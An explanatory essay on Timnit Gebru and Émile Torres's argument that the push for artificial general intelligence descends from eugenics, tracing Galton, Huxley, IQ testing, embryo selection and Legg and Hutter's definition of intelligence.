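# The eugenics critique of artificial general intelligence: Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres and the replies

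## The argument and the people who make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of AI system that could match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, and some of the world's best-funded technology companies say they are trying to build it. In their eugenics critique of AGI, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that this effort grew out of eugenics, the programme of improving a human population by influencing which people are born or which traits they inherit. In the twentieth century, eugenics led governments, including California's, to sterilise people whom officials judged unfit. Gebru and Torres argue that the AGI project keeps some of the prejudices of that tradition, and that its backers use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for harm. "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia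 through Artificial General Intelligence", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, is their fullest statement of the argument.

### AGI, AI ethics and AI safety

The people who want to build AGI disagree about what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, lists several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, described a program that solves complex problems in many domains, controls itself, and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, means a computer system with at least the real-time cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person, with no requirement for physical abilities.

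These definitions describe different machines. Programs and robots that together did most paid work without any inner life would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not Pennachin and Goertzel's. Voss's system might be unable to lift boxes, which a good deal of economically valuable work requires. Gebru treats the vagueness as part of her case. In *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, notes on one of her lectures, the student doabell records her going through a list of definitions and concluding that AGI sounds like "God can do anything".

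The dispute over the critique is roughly between two research communities that study what can go wrong with AI. AI ethics researchers work mainly on the harms of systems already in use, including discrimination and problems of labour and power. They might ask whether a face-recognition program misidentifies members of one group more often than another, and who is responsible when police accuse the wrong person. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. They might ask whether a system more capable than its developers would still let them correct it or switch it off.

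The border between AI ethics and AI safety is not clean. Gebru comes from AI ethics, while Torres comes from the circles where worry about AI and human extinction first took hold. Part of the quarrel is over the word "safety". Gebru and Torres use it in the engineering sense, as for a bridge or a drug, to mean that somebody has tested the thing for a stated use.

### Timnit Gebru

Gebru was born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents and came to the United States as a teenager. According to her Verso Books author profile, she earned a PhD at Stanford, worked at Apple and Microsoft, and became co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2018. By then she had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that works to improve the representation of Black people in the field.

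Much of Gebru's early reputation rests on *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software that she wrote with Joy Buolamwini. The software made far more errors on women of colour than on white men, according to *Alternativer Nobelpreis* in the German newspaper taz. The study is a model case of AI ethics research because the products were already on sale and the harm fell on identifiable people.

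Her next well-known paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, examined the risks of the trend towards ever larger language models, the text-generating programs behind today's chatbots. Bender (2022) lists these risks in lecture slides. Training harms the environment, and the harm falls unequally. The expense keeps many researchers out. The training data are full of dominant viewpoints "& worse", with little or no documentation, and the fluent text the models produce can reproduce oppression and mislead readers. The 2024 critique of AGI repeats several of these points.

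The paper also ended her time at Google, though the parties disagree about how. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out on 2 December 2020, after a long disagreement over the paper's release. According to the Right Livelihood foundation, which later gave her a prize, Google asked her to retract the paper or take her name off it, and fired her when she refused to do so without certain guarantees (relayed in BOL News, *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award*, 2026). Google said at the time that she had resigned, taz notes. Both versions could describe the same exchange, since an employer can treat a conditional refusal as a resignation. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people elsewhere had signed a petition against what they called her dismissal.

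In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, she wanted it to break up the concentration of power over AI and build local expertise instead. TIME describes two lines of work at DAIR. One is on the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom AI companies depend. The other is on the ideological roots of the people trying to build AGI, so the eugenics critique is one of the institute's main projects.

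On 30 September 2026 the Right Livelihood foundation named Gebru one of that year's four laureates of its prize, often called the "Alternative Nobel". In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), the foundation honours her for challenging concentrated power in AI and for pioneering technology rooted in "justice, lived experience and human agency". The citation does not mention AGI or eugenics.

### Émile Torres

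Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, belonged for many years to the community that studied existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The community later became known as "longtermist", after longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres says that the word dates from 2017 and that they joined the community well before then.

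In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation, Gebru asks Torres how they left longtermism. The first reason, which Torres calls the most embarrassing, is that they started reading scholars who were not white men, and the techno-utopian future they had been fairly enthusiastic about came to look impoverished. They had also studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of lives that may or may not come to exist, and found longtermism's arguments weaker than they had hoped, especially for a movement trying to shape UN policy and the decisions of billionaires. Another reason was the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres says many of these combined a vision of utopia with broadly utilitarian reasoning, and if the end is utopia and ends justify means, it is hard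 to say which means are ruled out.

Torres still cares about future generations, and cites climate change and the storage of nuclear waste as reasons to think far ahead. But they reject an obligation to colonise space and fill it with as many people as possible to maximise value.

### How the critique took shape

Gebru proposed the joint paper, and she was interested in eugenics from the start. She had been irritated for more than ten years by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find ways of doing the most good. She recalls an acquaintance returning from one of its conferences and saying that the keynote speaker, the investor Peter Thiel, had told the audience that saving the world meant working on AI. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine wiping people out outweighs everything else, because so many people could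 live in the future. Gebru thought this ridiculous, but at the time she could avoid the people who believed it. By 2023 they were funding and founding the leading companies in her field, and she felt that they were keeping her from doing her job.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym in the paper's title, TESCREAL, to save space. Whenever they wrote about an influential figure such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they had to list the movements he had belonged to, taken part in or helped to found. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru says she had expected AGI's link to eugenics to be indirect, but was persuaded that it was direct when she read Goertzel's work on AGI alongside his writings on cosmism, which look forward to beings beyond the human.

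During 2023, Gebru presented the idea in talks, and Torres curated a series for the magazine Truthdig called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". The last instalment, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explained the new acronym. *First Monday* published the full paper in April 2024.

According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the AGI movement had written. They also drew on investigative reporting about projects and the money that connects organisations, and on scholarship about the history of eugenics and transhumanism. This method traces ideas, people and funds, but it does not measure what the thousands of engineers at AI companies believe. Gebru and Torres do not say that it does. They hold that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race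 to build AGI even though many participants do not subscribe to them.

Other writers have connected AI with eugenics in different ways. In the book *Disabling Intelligences*, Williams argues that using generative AI for writing promotes conformity. Just Tech's review describes the book as criticising the "eugenic logics" behind this use. Gebru and Torres's version is the one that names companies and funders, and it has become the focus of debate.

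### The argument in seven premises

In the critics' own terms, and with the history first, the argument runs as follows.

1. Transhumanism descends from eugenics. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Torres says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed it by taking their own programme a step further: if selective breeding could produce the best possible version of humanity, why stop at humanity? Later transhumanists put genetic engineering and other technologies in the place of breeding. Gebru and Torres count this as a second wave of eugenics, with a new method and much the same aim.

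2. AGI's idea of intelligence descends from IQ testing. Gebru and Torres trace what they call an "obsession with IQ" in these movements back to the first eugenicists. In her talks Gebru has called the tests themselves "quite racist", a remark that Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* quotes in a hostile commentary. The critics find a trace of this past in the founding book on AGI, whose contributors acknowledged that "general intelligence" was close to a taboo subject, in part because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ, class and race.

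3. A connected group of movements carried both ideas into the AGI companies. Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the TESCREAL group and longtermism as the "galaxy brain" on top. Gebru's reason for treating seven movements as one is social as much as intellectual: their members go to the same conferences and take part in one another's projects. She sees them among the founders and funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

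4. Discriminatory attitudes persist there. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's page on the paper, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism, and calls them widespread within the movement to build AGI. Torres admits to having been "a bit oblivious" to them as a member, and says that once one starts looking they turn up everywhere. The critics go beyond a complaint about manners or private opinions. They hold that the attitudes come down from eugenics and that the result is AI systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

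5. General systems cannot be tested for safety. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do and the conditions in which it will do it. Gebru and Torres call a system "unscoped" when its makers have defined neither. For such a system, they argue, nobody can design the tests that would show what people should and should not use it for, and so it is unsafe by construction. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

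6. The language of safety and benefit deflects accountability. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself an "AI safety" organisation and a guardian of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products. Talk of machines that resemble people has a similar effect, in the critics' view, because it draws attention away from the firms that make them and from how those firms treat workers and users. Gebru was still pressing the point in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she charges Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with marketing their systems as "all-knowing" while lobbying to police themselves, so as to escape liability under existing law. Her name for this is regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

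7. Concern with extinction displaces present harms. Torres explains this with longtermist arithmetic. One estimate puts the number of people who could live in the accessible universe at 10^58, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty, which makes some 8 × 10^48 possible future people for each poor person alive today. Anyone who weighs them equally will find that almost nothing short of extinction matters much by comparison. Gebru thinks that this suits billionaires very well, because it allows an employer to regard racial discrimination in his own factory as a small concern beside saving humanity. In an interview with CNN late in 2026, which Fakti.bg reported, she extended the complaint to talk of geopolitical rivalry, which in her view also pushes algorithmic discrimination and opaque decision-making into the background.

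The paper's abstract, most of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, presents these claims in a different order. It opens with the claim that nobody can properly check an undefined system for safety. Gebru and Torres then use the eugenic ancestry to explain why so many people in the field treat building such a system as a goal that needs no defence, since they think engineering cannot justify it. A reader could agree that general systems are untestable without accepting the eugenic history, or could accept the whole lineage from the eugenicists to DeepMind and still think that engineers will find a way to test what DeepMind builds.

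## Eugenics, transhumanism and voluntary enhancement

The critics' first premise is that transhumanism descends from eugenics, and much of the evidence for this historical claim is in lectures and essays that eugenicists published. Opponents of eugenics disagree about what was wrong with it, and the answer determines how far the premise counts against people who now want to choose embryos or alter their own bodies.

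### Galton's programme and the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, a polymath and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In *Essays in Eugenics*, Galton (1909) defined it as the science of everything that improves a race's inborn qualities or develops them to the full. In practice, he wanted the "useful classes" to produce more than their share of the next generation.

Galton needed a scale to rank people by usefulness. He assumed that "civic worth", by which he meant a mixture of character, energy, intellect and physical power, varies much as height does, with most people near the middle and a few at either end. He then compared this distribution with Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted the inhabitants largely by what they earned. He classed workers on a regular 22 to 30 shillings a week as mediocre, and the casual poor and criminals as undesirable. Galton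 thought the two distributions matched fairly well. But Booth had recorded how people lived, so Galton could not tell from his figures what they had inherited.

Galton expected eugenics to rely mainly on public opinion, which already discouraged marriage between cousins. He hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He wrote that "what Nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly." He was willing to leave each class and sect its own ideals, provided that its best specimens were the ones who had children. Yet he concluded from the history of marriage customs that a society might one day restrict marriage on eugenic grounds as strictly as Christian countries forbade polygamy.

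Positive eugenics means encouraging favoured people to have children, and negative eugenics means preventing disfavoured people from having them. The Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907, pursued both. In *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) count an income-tax rebate for parents and the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 as early successes for the society. The rebate was meant to help the middle and professional classes afford children, and the Act let the authorities indefinitely detain people they judged "feeble-minded". The society also wanted a sterilisation law, but Parliament rejected its bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

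The campaigners for that bill relied on a calculation by R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. Fisher assumed that mental deficiency comes from a recessive gene, which a child must inherit from both parents to have the condition. He calculated that sterilising everyone with the condition would cut its frequency by 17.4% in one generation and by over 40% in three. The arithmetic is right for a condition that affects one person in a hundred, if people choose partners without regard to it. Even then, nine-tenths of the copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom the policy would not sterilise. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the same policy would cut the frequency by only about 2% in a generation. Fisher's assumption was also wrong, because intellectual disability has many causes rather than a single gene.

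American states carried out policies that the British eugenicists had only called for. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*. Aylward and colleagues note that testimony from geneticists helped to secure the ruling. Historians usually estimate that American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, about 20,000 of them in California. Germany's 1933 law led to several hundred thousand more sterilisations, and Nazi policy then escalated to mass murder.

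### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

Some of the sharpest critics of these laws were eugenicists themselves. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane said that American practice had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. He also accused the Eugenics Education Society of fighting the evils of economic inequality "by perpetuating that inequality". But he had sat on the founding council of Oxford University's eugenics society in 1913, and he continued to believe in a socially responsible form of eugenics. In his essay *Daedalus* (1923), he looked forward to gestation outside the womb and the use of genetics to improve human health and intelligence.

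Haldane is therefore a forerunner of both movements. The evidence linking them is weaker for the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. His book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) anticipated later transhumanists by imagining bodily implants and settlements in space, but it is about rebuilding bodies and does little to connect transhumanism with breeding.

The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, is the strongest link between eugenics and transhumanism. He promoted eugenics for about forty years. He argued for it in the *New Statesman* in *Eugenics and heredity* (Huxley, 1924), and in 1927 he signed a letter asking Britain's geneticists to join the eugenicists' society.

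Huxley's fullest statement on eugenics from between the wars is his 1936 lecture to that society, *Eugenics and Society*. In it he predicted that eugenics would become "part of the religion of the future". He wanted to identify "genetically inferior stocks" with more certainty and to make "superior stocks" reproduce faster. He thought neither was possible without a change of social system, because poverty hid people's inborn abilities. But he opposed Nazi race doctrine, and in the same lecture he dismissed the theory of Nordic supremacy as a myth.

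Huxley took these ideas with him to UNESCO. In *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, Bernhardt-Radu describes a 1946 pamphlet in which Huxley considered what would happen if the average IQ rose from 100 to 120. On the usual scale, where about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, the number above 160 would rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 380 in 100,000. Galton had argued, without figures, that raising the average would make very rare ability more common. UNESCO's preparatory commission rejected the pamphlet as policy and labelled it Huxley's personal view.

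Julian Huxley gave his existing hopes a new name in 1951. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, relates that Huxley sketched a new religion for the future that February and called it transhumanism. Huxley used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a 1957 essay, which made the word widely known.

Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* is milder than his record on eugenics. He compares humankind to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, and says that the species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The methods he recommends are education, spiritual training, handsome towns and a better social environment. He never uses the word "eugenics". He comes closest to the idea in a sentence that makes "quality of people, not mere quantity" the aim and calls for a concerted policy against population growth.

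A reader of the essay alone might miss its connection to eugenics, which Huxley had not given up. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to an essay from the University of Fribourg, and in June 1962 he gave the society's annual lecture for a second time. *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective* (Huxley, 1962), published in *Nature*, contains the substance of that lecture.

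Leading transhumanists dispute that any of this is their history. Max More, who led the extropian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, claims to have first used "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990. He says Huxley never turned his evolutionary outlook into a philosophy. The artist and theorist Natasha Vita-More calls the connection a misconception because, in her view, Huxley wanted people to create a better environment for themselves. Huxley's 1957 essay partly supports her reading.

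Dunér disagrees with them both. She finds that Huxley and the later transhumanists share a story in which human beings are unfinished, evolution is speeding up, and people must now grow up and take control of it. One close parallel is that Huxley described life as working against entropy, the tendency towards disorder, and More built his philosophy on "extropy", a word he used as its opposite. Dunér grants that similarity does not prove influence. She also finds a real difference, since many of the later transhumanists were libertarians who put the individual first, while Huxley wanted humanity to manage populations and the natural world with care.

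Torres's account therefore holds for Huxley, who was a eugenicist before, during and after the years he promoted transhumanism. It is weaker for the Californians who founded the present movement. They adopted his word and much of his story about evolution, perhaps without reading him, but dropped the collective plan that made him a eugenicist.

### Liberal eugenics and four cases

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended the individual version under the name "liberal eugenics" in the late 1990s. A liberal eugenic state would not promote any view of what makes a good human being. It would make sure that genetic techniques were safe and let parents decide whether to use them according to their own idea of a good life. Agar deliberately kept the word "eugenics". He thought the great wrong of the earlier eugenics was that governments had imposed a single ideal on everybody.

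The sterilisation laws combined coercion, the ranking of people and an aim at a whole population, but these features do not always occur together. The British tax rebate forced nobody to do anything, yet it was still a eugenic policy because its supporters had ranked the classes and wanted more children from the upper ones. This is a problem for the view, which many people would hold, that eugenics was wrong because it used force.

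| Case | Is there coercion? | Does it rank people? | Does it aim at a population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sterilisation | Yes | Yes, officials decide who is fit to have children | Yes |
| Prenatal screening | Usually not in law, though doctors or relatives may press | Disputed | Some public programmes may; a couple rarely does |
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Not as companies now sell it | It ranks embryos by a predicted score | Few parents do, but some promoters do |
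| Enhancement of consenting adults | No, unless employers or rivals make it hard to refuse | Not necessarily | Not usually, though Huxley hoped for it |

The word "eugenics" fits the enhancement of adults least well. Someone who takes a drug to improve their memory doesn't change who is born or what anyone inherits. Gebru and Torres can still count this as eugenics, because their "second wave" covers improvement by genetic and other technology. But all it then has in common with the Virginia law is the aim of improving human beings, which many schools and hospitals share in some form.

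Prenatal screening is a harder case. Suppose a health service offers every pregnant woman a free test for some condition, all of them accept, and nine in ten of those with a positive result end the pregnancy. Although nobody has forced them, births of children with the condition fall by nine-tenths, more than twice the reduction that Fisher promised from three generations of sterilization. Disability-rights advocates argue that this result is eugenic regardless of intent. They add that the choices are less free than they look, since parents make them in a society that supports disabled people badly, and often on the advice of doctors who know the condition only from the clinic. As the number of people with the condition falls, those who remain may also have fewer allies when they ask for services.

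The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind and supported legal abortion, objected that a prenatal test encourages parents to treat a single trait as the whole of a future child. The usual reply is that a woman may be judging what she and her family can manage, not the worth of people who live with the condition. Both can be true at the same clinic, but the reply, if it is right, defends only the woman. The health service still has to justify which conditions it chose to test for and what it chose to tell her about them.

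In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of "procreative beneficence", which holds that couples who can choose among possible children have a moral reason to choose the one they expect to have the best life. He applies it to intelligence as well as disease. Parents may still refuse, and he does not want the state to compel them, but he thinks a couple who ignored genetic information about their possible children would need a reason.

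Savulescu's argument gains some strength from the fact that selection determines which child exists, rather than making any child healthier or cleverer. A child who grew from the second-best embryo cannot complain that the parents should have picked the best one, because that embryo would have become somebody else. His critics answer that "the best life" brings the ranking back in. They doubt that anybody can judge the quality of a life from a genome, and they point out that much of what makes a disabled life hard is caused by other people.

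The duty Savulescu describes is owed within the family, not to the nation as Galton's was. Sellers of embryo tests can blur this difference. Pete Shanks, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), accepts that these companies would almost certainly disown "race betterment" and racial hierarchy. But he objects that they present their tests as a good investment for families and for the country, and so revive the old idea that having better babies is a civic responsibility.

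### What choosing among embryos could achieve

How much embryo selection can raise intelligence matters a good deal. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom treated this as a statistical problem in 2014, and their reasoning is short enough to work through by hand.

If half of the variance in IQ comes from genes whose effects simply add up, the best of ten embryos from one couple should come out about 11.5 points above the average of the ten. IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, and so a variance of 15², or 225. The genetic half of that is 112.5. Roughly half of this genetic variance lies among children of the same parents, so one couple's embryos differ with a variance of about 56, or a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

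This assumes a test that reads every relevant gene perfectly. With a real test, the expected gain depends on the share of the variation in IQ that the test can predict, written R². The gain is 15 × √(R²/2), multiplied by 1.54 for ten embryos or 1.16 for five.

| Share of IQ variation that the test predicts | Gain from the best of five | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
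| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 50% (the perfect test) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Having more embryos to choose from helps only a little. With a perfect test, going from ten embryos to a hundred would add about seven points, and few couples in fertility treatment get even ten. Better tests help more, but the gain grows with the square root of the test's quality, so a test has to become four times as good to double the gain. Karavani and colleagues concluded in 2019 that selection had limited use with the predictors then available.

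Even the estimates in the middle rows of the table are probably too high. Part of a test's accuracy in the general population comes from differences between families, such as parents' schooling, which do not help to tell siblings apart. The tests are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European volunteers in genetic studies. The figures are averages, and many couples who paid for the highest-scoring embryo would have had a cleverer child from one of the others.

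The tests are nonetheless on the market. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the start-up Nucleus, which advertised on the New York subway with the words "Have your best baby", offers to screen embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the price of fertility treatment. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, traces his interest to a cousin who died in her sleep at fifteen, probably of an undiagnosed but treatable heart disorder. The company has published simulations, which have not been peer reviewed, in which screening lowers the risk of several common diseases by 27 to 67 percent.

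### Smarter people to solve AI alignment

The same *Mother Jones* article describes the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose career links AI with human enhancement, as the critics do. He spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies how to keep superhuman AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos, which every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts. He hopes that parents will use such techniques to have more intelligent children, and that some of these children will work out how to give an AI system goals compatible with human survival.

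He expects AGI to take a fairly long time. According to Mother Jones, he puts the chance of an AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 percent. The plan depends on having that time, since a child born in 2028 would be 22 in 2050 and only starting out in research. Today's embryo tests would also not be enough. A gain of three or four points would hardly produce minds unlike any the field has had, which may be why the project argues for editing.

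Some of the richest people in AI are paying for work on genetic optimisation. The magazine lists Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and his husband, Marc Andreessen and the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin among its backers. Elon Musk has stayed out of the field because of what he called "the Hitler problem".

The project's answer to that problem is a long essay, *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, which argues that the many kinds of eugenicist shared a belief in one universal set of good traits that society ought to pass on as widely as it can. Force followed easily from that belief, because it implied that anyone who chose differently was damaging something that belonged to everybody. The essay rejects the easy defence that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. A government that paid light-skinned people to have children would force nobody and prevent no births, but its policy would plainly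 be eugenic.

The author compares traits to speech. There are good and bad things to say, but it does not follow that a ministry should make people say the good ones. The author holds that some traits, including high intelligence and kindness, really are better than others, but denies that this entitles anybody to impose them. In the author's account, a eugenicist thinks "someone" should decide what "good" means, while the author's own answer is "no one", or rather each person for themselves, and parents on behalf of children who cannot yet decide. A version of the essay on another site also lists abhorrence of any central body that makes genetic choices as a contrast with eugenics.

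A narrower definition of eugenics would not satisfy disability-rights advocates, since nine couples in ten can make the same choice without a central body. It also would not satisfy critics who see parents as imposing an ideal on a child. The author acknowledges this second objection but sets it aside, arguing that the narrower definition separates historical abuses from acceptable uses more clearly. That is a reason to prefer the definition, but it does not show that the parents' choice is harmless.

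The essay itself raises a more practical difficulty, using the example of parents who want sons six feet eight inches tall. If taller men do better, every couple has a reason to want a son taller than the neighbours' sons, and the whole generation could end up at that height with nobody better off. A commenter replied that the author's own commitments seem to rule out every plausible way of preventing such a race, leaving only moral appeals to parents. The author accepted that there was "a significant tension" between leaving decisions to individuals and admitting that some decisions cannot be left to them.

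Benson-Tilsen's own reason for wanting cleverer children raises the same tension. The essay warns against pooling reproductive goals into collective ones "unless absolutely necessary", but he wants a generation able to solve AI alignment, which is a collective goal. He might answer that human survival meets that condition, or that parents will choose for their own reasons, which need not be his. Huxley's proposals of 1946 also left the decision to couples, who would go to a clinic for genetic advice. But Huxley wanted the less "endowed" to have fewer children, while the Berkeley project doesn't ask anyone to have fewer.

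## Measuring intelligence, from IQ tests to definitions of AGI

The critics' second premise is that AGI's idea of intelligence comes from IQ testing. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a statistical finding that greatly influenced IQ tests, and psychologists still disagree about what he found.

### Spearman's general factor

Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, and found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests they have studied. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing that every test draws partly on one general ability, which he called g, and partly on something specific to that test.

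Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle-solving. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.72 and with puzzles at 0.63, while arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.56. Spearman's theory gives each test a "loading", which is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is simply their loadings multiplied together. Call the loadings a, b and c:

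a × b = 0.72  a × c = 0.63  b × c = 0.56

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the last gives a² = 0.81, so a is 0.9. Then b is 0.8 and c is 0.7, and one factor reproduces all the correlations exactly. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with g, here 81% for vocabulary, 64% for arithmetic and 49% for puzzles.

The fit proves very little, because one can nearly always find three loadings to match three positive correlations. A fourth test makes a real check possible, since it adds three correlations but only one loading. If a memory test has a loading of 0.6, its correlations with the others should be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and any other set of figures would mean that something besides g affects the correlations. Real tests usually come close to this pattern without matching it, since two verbal tests, for example, share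 something that a puzzle lacks. Many psychologists therefore prefer a hierarchy with g at the top and narrower abilities below it.

### Godfrey Thomson's alternative

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise in a mind with no general ability. For example, if a mind were made of 10,000 small, unrelated elements and each test drew on a random selection of them, vocabulary might use 8,100, arithmetic 6,400 and puzzles 4,900.

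By chance alone, the vocabulary and arithmetic tests will share about 5,184 elements, which is 81% of 6,400. If every element counts equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals, which here is 5,184 ÷ 7,200, or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles and 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. A memory test that used 3,600 elements would pass the four-test check as well. These tests correlate only because each uses many small elements, some of which are bound to be the same.

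Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities might start out unrelated and then strengthen one another as they develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn arithmetic from a book. This also produces positive correlations among all the abilities.

Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of Spearman's, cannot show which of these accounts is right. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) raises this as an objection to treating g as a cause. The paper allows that the objection might not apply if g is only shorthand for the fact that people who do well on some tests tend to do well on others. An IQ score can still be useful on that reading. It is fairly stable over a person's life, predicts how they will do at school, and can run in families. None of this requires the score to measure a single thing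 in the head.

### How eugenicists used the tests

Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in Paris in 1905 to find children who needed special education. His test had thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins, and it compared each child with others of the same age. The German psychologist William Stern turned the result into a quotient by dividing a child's mental age by their real age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

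The test's purpose changed when it reached the United States. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes how a group of American psychologists who were also active eugenicists adopted it to rank people. One of them, Lewis Terman of Stanford, published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that it would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". He worried about the "unusually prolific breeding" of those he considered inferior. Courts soon used such results. In *Buck v. Bell*, Virginia's evidence for sterilising Carrie Buck included a test that gave her a mental age of nine.

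During the First World War, the same circle of psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the data in a 1923 book that ranked the "Nordic" race highest and Black Americans lowest, with southern and central Europeans in between but closer to the bottom. But in his own data, immigrants who had lived in America for more than twenty years scored about as well as American-born recruits, while recent arrivals scored much lower. Brigham concluded that the quality of immigrants was falling, though the simplest explanation is that the tests rewarded familiarity with American life. He later admitted that his analysis of racial difference was baseless, but by then, in Cave's account, the book had already strengthened the case for segregation and for much stricter immigration laws.

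The statisticians also contributed to eugenic thinking. In 1912 Spearman and a colleague, Bernard Hart, wrote that one could imagine a minimum score for the right to vote and, above all, for the right to have children. Thomson rejected Spearman's theory of g but shared some of the eugenicists' fears. In 1946 he lectured to the Eugenics Society on the danger that national intelligence was falling because less able parents had larger families. He also helped run a survey to test this, which gave Scottish eleven-year-olds in 1947 the same examination that an earlier group had taken in 1932. The average score was slightly higher in 1947.

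Eugenicists needed a single scale for ranking people, and it made little practical difference to them whether a person's score had one cause or many. So a definition of AGI could do without g, the general factor proposed to explain IQ scores, and still keep the single scale, which is the part of IQ testing that did the harm.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientist Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, when Goertzel and Pennachin needed a title for their book. (A researcher named Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, but few people had noticed.) Legg also helped to write the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began by collecting definitions that psychologists had given, and looked for what these had in common. They settled on this: "Intelligence measures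 an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns the sentence into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The symbol Σ means that one adds up results over every environment whose rules a computer could calculate.
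- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total cannot go above 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

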